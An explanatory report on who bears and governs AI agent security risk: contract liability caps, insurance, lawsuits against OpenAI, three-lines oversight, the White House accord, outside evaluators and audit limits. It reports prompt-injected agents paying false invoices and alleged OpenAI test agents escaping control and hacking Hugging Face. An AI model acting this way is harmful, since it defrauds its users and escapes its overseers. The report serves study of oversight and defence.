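Contracts usually decide how businesses divide a loss. Suppliers of business software commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had such caps in their standard business terms in 2025. If the retailer pays €20,000 a year for its agent and loses €500,000, such a cap would limit its recovery to 4% of the loss, even if the supplier was clearly at fault.

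A small customer probably can't remove the liability cap, but it may be able to negotiate a higher one for leaks of personal data. It should also ask for prompt warnings about new weaknesses, and for logs detailed enough to show what went wrong. Without the logs, it may not be able to prove a claim even for losses within the cap.

Insurance can cover part of the rest, depending on the policy's wording. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general business liability policies. A company whose policy includes such a clause would need other insurance for those claims.

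Cyber insurance is an alternative, but an older policy may not cover an attack on an agent. Suppose the retailer's policy covers losses from "unauthorised access" to its computers. In the false invoice case, nobody broke in, and the agent paid with its own valid key. The insurer could argue that this was a mistaken payment, which many policies cover only up to a lower limit or not at all. Before connecting the agent to its bank account, the retailer should ask the insurer to state in writing whether the policy covers such a payment.

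Insurers also set security conditions. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multifactor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel it. An insurer could likewise seek to cancel the policy of a company that says a person approves every large payment when its AI agent can make them alone.

### The first court cases

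Three lawsuits over OpenAI's agents were pending in early December 2026.

| Who sued | When | Main legal claims | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit | 29 September | Breach of California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws | To hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face attack |
| Florida's attorney general | Around the end of September | Unsafe product and misleading statements about safety | A ban on developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party |
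| California's attorney general | 16 November | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Court-ordered changes, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per defendant for each violation |

LASST's case depends on whether a company can escape liability because its software acted by itself. The group argues that developers can't avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it" (quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026).

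California's case is broader. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The incidents were not all successful attacks. The state also says an agent escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the earlier failure was an isolated incident.

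OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That argument could help the company show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it could also help the state, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

One flaw in Hugging Face's software for processing datasets exposed passwords and other secrets, and another let an intruder run code on its servers. If Hugging Face sued for damages, OpenAI might argue that the company should bear part of the loss because of these flaws. That argument is less useful against California, which is suing over the danger to the public.

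Courts have little to guide them in deciding who is liable when an AI system's security fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because victims can rarely trace a harm to one design choice or one company. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

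A Canadian tribunal's ruling against Air Canada suggests that companies are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, although the case involved no attacker. The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Retailers and banks that use chatbots should expect the same result. The tribunal had no reason to consider whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier, or whether it would still have been liable if an attacker had tricked the chatbot.

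## Oversight roles inside a company

A court can hold a company responsible for its chatbot without deciding which employee should have prevented the failure, so the company has to decide that itself, preferably beforehand. It has three different jobs to assign.

The furniture retailer needs people to do three jobs for its invoice agent. The first is to run the safeguards, which means setting the daily spending cap, keeping the supplier register up to date and watching the log. The second is to check that the safeguards work, for instance by sending the agent a false bill and seeing whether the payment system refuses to pay it. The third is to oversee the other two by deciding how large a loss the retailer can tolerate, paying for the work, and stepping in when a check fails and nobody fixes the problem.

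Oversight suffers when one person holds two of these jobs. An engineer who set the cap will mostly test it against the attacks it was meant to stop. A manager who runs the agent and reports on it to the directors can leave a bad month out of the reports.

### The three lines model

Many companies divide these jobs using the "three lines" model, which spread rapidly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) traces the model's first explicit mention to about 2003. The IIA, an international association of internal auditors, published the current version, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, in 2020 and updated it in 2024.

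The first line consists of the people who make and run the company's products and manage the risks those products create. The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge them. The IIA gives information security as an example. Internal audit is the third line. Its staff examine everyone else's work and report to the board, which oversees all three lines.

A security chief is part of management, and the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Internal auditors are independent because the board hires and fires the head of audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the head of audit without managers present. Auditors also make no management decisions and give no opinion on anything they were recently responsible for, so an auditor who had just been in charge of the invoice agent's spending cap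 couldn't audit it.

The three lines of defence model is widely used, but nobody has really shown that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions of risk.

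Critics say that second-line staff often work too closely with the people who earn the money, know too little to challenge them, and may see only what the first line chooses to show them. AI makes the lack of knowledge a bigger problem. Even the staff who repaired OpenAI's crashed service before the Hugging Face attack missed the warning, and reviewers with less technical knowledge would probably not have done better. Most of these criticisms are about weak reviewers, so a company should worry more about who does the reviewing than about how many lines of oversight it has.

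AI developers were late to adopt the model. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that research labs such as OpenAI had adopted it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report that developers were paying outsiders to test particular AI models and held ordinary security certificates. The researchers found little evidence that anyone independent was checking whether a whole company followed its own safety rules.

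### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that chief executives Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google) signed. Elon Musk signed for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI because Musk's AI business is now part of SpaceX.

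The accord's four layers resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording of each. The accord gave no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the federal AI task force on 3 December.

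| Layer | Commitment | Deadline | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; make sure models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strong the controls must be |
| Checking team | Empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Who appoints the team and who can overrule it |
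| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, how they test, whether they publish and when they finish |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the work, receive reports and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | How the committee works and what it must do about a serious finding |

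All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

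The one-page document gets the main thing right, because it separates running the safeguards from checking them and sends the results of both to directors. But its requirement that the checking team make sure "any issues are remediated" could merge the two jobs again. The team can press engineers to fix a fault, but if it makes the repair itself, it will later be checking its own work, which the IIA's rules for internal auditors are meant to prevent.

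The December statement is even looser. As quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, monitoring models is part of the internal controls, and the team and the auditor are supposed to check that those controls work. A company could satisfy the December wording by having the team monitor its models, with nobody checking whether the monitoring works.

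The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably test against. A board committee that meets in January may therefore have no audit report, and could do little more than confirm that the team and the auditor are in place.

The accord doesn't define an independent director either. This matters at companies such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board. The accord also doesn't define independence for the outside auditor. Desai (2026), who heads a company that sells such assessments, criticises this gap in *Schellman CEO*.

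The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. The law firm notes that the accord refers to companies "deploying" frontier models, a far larger group than the six that signed.

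The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary and contains a similar idea. As Gomez and colleagues explain, a developer that signs it must document who is responsible for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The developer can choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment.

### Who could own AI security in an ordinary company

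The retailer hasn't signed the accord and couldn't staff four layers. It needs an owner for AI security, someone who decides how to protect each AI system and makes sure it is done. The usual candidates are the chief information security officer, who runs the security department; a chief AI officer, who leads the company's use of AI; the product owner, who is in charge of one system; and a committee of several departments.

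| Owner | Authority needed | Budget needed | Knowledge needed | How the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer | To block or switch off any AI system, including one that another department bought | Money for testing agents, on top of ordinary security | How models fail, as well as networks and accounts | Hears about an agent after its launch, or treats it like any other program |
| Chief AI officer | Over accounts and passwords, which usually belong to the IT department | Security staff, as well as money for AI projects | Security, as well as models | Has to get AI adopted, and so approves risky projects |
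| Product owner | To change the agent's permissions and delay its launch | Part of the product's budget, reserved for security | Enough security to spot a dangerous permission | Protects one system and overlooks what it shares with others |
| Joint committee | To make decisions that bind every department | Its own money, which committees often lack | Members who between them know the business, the models and security | Nobody acts between meetings |

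The shared service account from the earlier example shows why product owners aren't enough. Each of the three programs could have a careful owner, but nobody would be responsible for the key the programs share.

A committee would probably spot that problem because it brings the three owners together. It would be much less useful if the invoice agent started paying a fraudster on a Friday night, because somebody would need to be able to switch the agent off without calling a meeting.

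A chief AI officer probably understands prompt injection better than anyone else in the company, but the company hired this person to get AI into use. Someone whose bonus depends on launching ten agents this year shouldn't have the final say on whether those agents are safe.

The security officer is the best single choice, because the security department already restricts accounts, keeps logs and isolates machines, and these measures limit the damage even when a model follows instructions in a hostile email. But a security officer may not know what a normal invoice looks like. The retailer should have the security officer set the minimum rules, keep the register of agents and control the off switch, and let the head of accounts set the invoice agent's spending limits within those rules. A director who does neither job could test the controls with a false bill every three months. This keeps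 security, spending limits and testing in separate hands without creating a new department.

Surveys suggest that companies haven't settled on who should oversee AI. In July 2024 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries for *The State of AI* (2025). Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said that the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance and 17% said that the board was. On average they named two leaders, which might reflect a sensible division of work or might mean that nobody has decided who is responsible. McKinsey sells advice on the subject, and it asked about governance in general, which is much broader than security. The survey also predates most companies' use of AI agents.

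### One accountable person, or one person to blame?

If a company names one accountable person, staff know whom to warn, and that person has a strong reason to ask awkward questions before a launch. Someone who knew they would be held responsible for any escape might have connected the two warnings OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack.

The objection to holding one person responsible for security is that this person often takes the blame for a failure they had no power to prevent. A security officer may have asked for more staff and been refused, or advised against a launch that the chief executive then ordered.

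This objection gets some support from the case of SolarWinds, the software company whose certificate failed to reveal the intruders in its systems. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about its security. It didn't sue the chief executive, who had far more control over the budget. The evidence against Brown included his own internal presentations warning that the company's security was poor.

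In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the SEC's claim that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls. The remaining claims mainly concerned a statement on the company's website that described its security as much better than internal documents did. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025.

It is fair to hold an officer accountable for a misleading public statement, since anyone can refuse to put their name to one. But Brown spent two years as a defendant, though no court found him liable, and his case gave security officers a reason to write down fewer of the warnings that boards depend on.

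British banking rules handle the problem better. Since 2016, senior managers at banks have had written statements of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager, but only if they show that he or she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A manager who asked for funding, was refused and told the board about the danger would have a good defence.

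Regulators have applied these rules to a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Carlos Abarca, then the bank's chief information officer, was responsible for managing the supplier that ran the system, and had relied on its assurances without adequately checking whether it was ready. In 2023 a regulator fined him £81,620, in addition to the £48.65 million penalty TSB had already paid.

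Abarca had the authority to demand better evidence from the supplier, unlike an officer whose chief executive overrules every objection. On this evidence, a company should name one responsible person and put that person's powers in writing along with the duties. For AI security, those powers should include stopping a system, spending a set budget and going straight to the board. A company that won't grant them should name the chief executive instead, because the chief executive will be making the decisions.

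### What a board committee can judge

Most directors couldn't judge whether a model is safe, but they can ask many useful questions without that expertise. A committee can ask who approved switching off the safeguards for a test, how many serious faults have stayed open for more than three months, and whether anyone has refused the auditor access. A director at OpenAI could have asked in June whether the software that scans models' reasoning was running on every hacking test. It wasn't, and a director with no technical training could have understood why that mattered.

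Test results are harder for directors to judge. Managers might tell the committee that an agent resisted 89% of attacks, but a score like that can fall sharply against new attacks, as the January 2025 hijacking test showed. A technical adviser would immediately ask who wrote the attacks and how often they tried. Without an adviser, a director might record the score without questioning it.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of internal audit. Model audits test what a model does. They are the most direct, but they cost a lot and go out of date quickly. System audits cover areas such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of weights. Governance audits examine who can approve a release and how warnings reach the company's leaders. They are the cheapest and stay valid the longest. They are also the easiest for a director to follow, so a lay committee may be tempted to spend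 its time on them and learn little about the models themselves.

Yearly audits also lag behind releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major releases came about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits.

The IIA describes internal audit as the board's "eyes and ears", which such a committee lacks. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that the auditors could also act as a contact point for whistleblowers. But Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit department, and that the benefits depend on whether the individual auditors can recognise bad practice.

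A direct route to the board matters because executives can ignore warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that's accurate, a committee that received only the executives' own reports might not have heard about the warnings.

American law already deals with a similar problem in accounting. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committees of listed companies have had the right to hire their own advisers at the company's expense. The accord gives its safety committees no such right, and doesn't specify whether they can delay a release. A committee without that power that receives an alarming report can only ask the executives who favor the release to reconsider it.

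## What outside audits and certificates can show

A board committee that doubts the executives' account can ask an outsider to check it. Customers, insurers and regulators need such checks even more, because they rarely see inside an AI company. They want assurance, which means evidence that safeguards exist and work, gathered by someone able to judge it.

### Five kinds of assurance

If the furniture retailer asks a prospective new supplier of its mail assistant for proof that the product is secure, it could get any of five quite different replies. Salespeople may call almost any of them an "audit".

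An audit against criteria compares what a company does with written requirements, such as those in ETSI's standard.

A technical evaluation tests what a system does. A tester might send the assistant several hundred hostile emails and count how many work. Often the test has no pass mark and the testers use their own methods, as in the outside tests that OpenAI arranges before releasing models.

An attestation report gives an accountant's formal opinion on a claim by a company's managers. Software companies mostly use SOC 2, whose criteria come from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A "type 1" report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A "type 2" report covers how well the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

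A certificate is a short statement that an organisation or product met a standard, such as ISO 27001. The AI Act's conformity assessment takes place before a high-risk system goes on sale.

| Kind | Who sets the criteria | What the assessor examines | How long the result holds | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit against criteria | A standards body, a regulator or the customer | Documents, settings and a sample of records | The date or period examined | Whoever the contract names |
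| Technical evaluation | Usually the tester, within an agreed scope | The behaviour of one version of a system | Until the model, tools or attacks change | Depends on the contract; sometimes everyone |
| SOC 2 report | The AICPA; the company describes its own system | Controls over security and any other subjects the company adds | One date (type 1) or a past period (type 2) | Customers and others who agree to keep it confidential |
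| ISO 27001 certificate | International standards bodies | How the company manages security | Three years, with yearly checks | Anyone can see the certificate, but rarely the findings |
| AI Act conformity assessment | EU law, with help from harmonised standards | A high-risk system and its documentation | Until a substantial modification, or until an outside body's certificate expires | Mainly the authorities |

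Audits and certificates overlap, since a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate both come from audits against criteria. The retailer should check the scope and date first. A SOC 2 report on the supplier's billing system doesn't help the retailer judge the assistant, and a report on January to June won't cover a model the supplier installed in August.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 hostile emails and every one fails. If the true success rate of such attacks is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. A clean result would be even less likely if the true rate were higher, so the upper limit on the rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. After n attempts with no success, this limit is roughly 3 divided by n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three."

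If the retailer gets 10,000 hostile emails a year, a rate of 1% means 100 successful attacks, which cost €500,000 in the earlier example.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes that remain possible among 10,000 hostile emails |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or zero. But a system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the 300-email test about 74% of the time and then let through about ten attacks a year. If one of the 300 emails had worked, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 160 attacks a year.

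This assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose an automated tool produced the 300 emails by rewording ten ideas 30 times each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The tester has then made only ten independent attempts, and the limit is about 26%.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those tried. In the January 2025 hijacking test, repeating the old attacks, however many times, would not have shown how well the new ones worked. A real attacker who finds an email that works will send it again, so the retailer's hostile emails won't be a random mix of good and bad attempts.

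Ordinary audits have the same problem because they rely on samples. If an auditor checks 25 randomly chosen accounts and finds that the right person approved each one, up to about 11% of all accounts could still lack proper approval.

### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor is independent if it can reach and publish an unfavourable conclusion without suffering for it. Its independence depends on who pays it, who selects it, who decides the scope, how much it can see, and who controls publication.

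Payment can bias an assessor even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the assessor may want to be hired again. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, all paying equally, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, the companies would pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no assessor depended on one company's money.

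BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that under the international standard ISAE 3000, a regulator or another third party can commission the assessment, so the company being assessed doesn't have to choose the assessor. BABL AI itself sells AI audits.

Scope and access determine what an honest assessor can find. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess a product correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. For example, an auditor who examined only the public version of ChatGPT would have learned nothing about the test models that broke into Hugging Face.

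### METR at Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

METR depends little on developers for money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it can offend a developer without endangering its finances. But Anthropic selected METR, and METR needs developers' cooperation to do its job.

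The team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. In an earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of the company's risk report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak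 survey. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. That is a fair criticism of any claim to have checked the whole company, but it matters less for a narrow question, such as whether an agent could get around the monitoring.

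METR's recommended assessments also cover only part of AI security. They deal with misaligned models, agents that might cause serious harm without being caught, and the speed of AI research. None is designed to test whether a criminal gang could steal a model's weights, so a favourable METR report could not replace a test against RAND's SL3.

Giving outsiders this much access also creates a new target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

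### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their terms.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
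| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training and help fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but these agreements fall well short of that. Apollo can freely interview only staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the four can read the company's internal messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

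The publication rules are better than Apollo's access. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rules are weaker on what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This restriction protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it can also stop Apollo from publishing an employee's warning when no document records it, which is when the warning is most valuable.

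Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) rejects the label "independent". (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) This criticism is too harsh for METR, which can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but about right for Goodfire, whose work looks more like consulting.

The bigger gap is in what the programme covers. OpenAI presents it as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But thezvi points out that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Their assessments also cover only some of the controls that an outside auditor is meant to check under the accord.

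### SOC 2 with AIUC-1

The retailer's supplier is more likely to buy a standard product than to have METR in its offices. Desai describes a new product from the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and includes technical tests every three months.

Combining a SOC 2 audit with hostile-email testing makes sense because an auditor can check accounts, logs and approvals without ever sending the assistant a hostile email, and a tester may never find out who holds the administrator's password. Testing every three months is a big improvement on testing once a year, but a supplier that updates its assistant weekly will release about 13 versions between tests.

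In a SOC 2 examination, the supplier normally selects and pays the auditor. The supplier can't rewrite the criteria, so it has less control than a company that negotiates its own evaluation, but it can still define the system being examined narrowly. The retailer should therefore check that the certificate covers the same assistant, with the same tools, that it plans to buy.

AIUC's interests could conflict. Paying for customers' losses gives it a reason to set strict tests, but it also earns money from certificates and so benefits when plenty of customers pass.

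### Self-assessment under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and education. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Fortune (2026) overstated the law when it reported that high-risk systems, such as those used to underwrite loans, must undergo an external conformity assessment.

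Outside bodies have a larger role elsewhere:

- A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can assess itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.
- Makers of products such as medical devices and lifts follow the assessment procedure in their existing product law, which often involves a notified body.

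A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five years for products covered by existing safety laws. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Self-assessment is not independent by any test. The competitor in the earlier credit-scoring example, which tested its model with only 30 false records, would decide for itself whether 30 was enough. It would be legally responsible for that decision, and an authority could later examine its documents and penalise it, but this gives it a reason to be honest only if authorities actually check. Assessment by a notified body is more independent, although the provider still usually chooses and pays that body.

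### AVERI's assurance levels

Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, launched the non-profit AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier developers. The paper published with the launch proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how confident an auditor can be in their conclusions. RAND's security levels measure the security itself, so an audit at a high AAL could still find that a company's security is very poor.

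| Level | Length | Typical access | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Deeper technical access, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
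| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything about all models, with continuous monitoring | Tampered hardware; very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The cost figures are rough estimates.

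On this scale, METR's access at Anthropic falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3. METR has broad access and takes no money from the company, but AAL-3 calls for several auditors over several years with nothing off limits. OpenAI's assessments are closer to AAL-1. Apollo's four months would be long enough for AAL-2, but its four questions are much narrower than a review of the company's practices.

The paper's most useful idea is that a favourable conclusion should expire automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and using software to watch for daily changes in a system's settings. An auditor of the retailer's assistant could record the model version, the list of tools and the spending cap, and withdraw the conclusion if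 any of them changed.

The proposal comes from people who would benefit from it. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, and The Decoder reports that AIUC also helps fund AVERI. Still, the paper lists what each kind of audit can't detect, which companies that sell audits seldom mention.

### Should an auditor need a licence?

The accord lets the six companies hire any auditor they like. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, then examines them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. The developer would have kept its promise, and customers might take the report as approval of the whole system. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also wants rules for auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market protects the public and stops careless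 auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both work for firms that sell audits, and stricter qualifications would probably bring those firms more business. That is a reason to look at each proposed rule separately.

Formal accreditation is the most doubtful requirement. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work at small research organisations and aren't accredited auditors. A rule written around the existing audit profession could exclude them and admit firms that are expert in access logs but know little about models. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the skills needed. Brundage and colleagues would solve this by having a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report.

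A government list of approved auditors could leave out the most competent ones for political reasons. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials distrusted the best-qualified groups because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development.

Another reply is that flexible assessment suits a fast-changing technology. National Law Review observes that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete. That is a good reason not to fix test methods in law, but it applies poorly to conflict-of-interest rules, which change slowly. A ban on auditors assessing controls they designed would make as much sense in ten years as it does today. Such a ban, along with disclosure of payments, scope and refused access, would address most of the criticism without requiring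 a licence.

### Do certificates reduce losses?

The best-known evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. The "Plus" version adds hands-on testing, and both certificates last a year.

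The UK government has reported that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But companies choose whether to certify, and careful companies are more likely to do so, which may explain some of the difference.

Suppose that the certificate has no effect, and that each year careful firms make one claim per 100 firms and careless firms make ten. If 90% of certified firms and 20% of other firms are careful, the certified firms make 1.9 claims per 100 and the others make 8.2. The certified firms would have 77% fewer claims only because more of them are careful.

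Careful firms may be more likely to get certified, but that effect alone would have to be extreme to produce a 92% gap. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careful firms would need to make only about a twelfth as many claims as the careless ones. So certification probably has some real benefit, though nobody can tell how much from the 92% figure.

Compulsory certification gives better evidence than voluntary certification because careless firms have to take part too. The British wealth manager St. James's Place required the firms in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. There was no comparison group, so incidents might have fallen anyway, but the drop is harder to attribute to careful firms choosing to get certified.

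Neither figure applies to certificates for AI agents. Software updates and firewalls are well-understood defences against common attacks, but prompt injection has no complete cure that a certificate could require, and Cyber Essentials doesn't test for it. AIUC-1 is too new to have a long record of insurance claims. Insurers could start collecting evidence now by comparing companies that certified because a large customer insisted with similar companies whose customers didn't ask.

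## What governments should set, check and enforce

Forcing an AI developer to admit an inspector or hold back a dangerous model takes legal power. Insurers and customers lack that power, though an insurer can refuse to cover a careless developer and a customer can buy from someone else.

### Four public jobs

Governments have four jobs in AI security. The first is to set standards for how much protection developers must provide. The second is to test what models can do and whether their safeguards hold. The third is to supervise companies between tests, for example by checking who can copy the weights and whether anyone has switched off the monitoring. The fourth is to punish failures through fines, court orders and damages.

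A country can do one of these jobs well and barely do another. The table shows who held each in early December 2026.

| Job | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | NIST, whose standards are voluntary for companies; some states, by law | Parliament and Council, by law; CEN, CENELEC and ETSI fill in the detail | The government and the NCSC, through a voluntary code |
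| Testing models | CAISI and a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), if developers agree | The Commission's AI Office, for general-purpose models | The AI Security Institute (AISI), if developers agree |
| Supervising companies | No federal body with powers written for this job | The AI Office for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for high-risk systems | No AI-specific supervisor |
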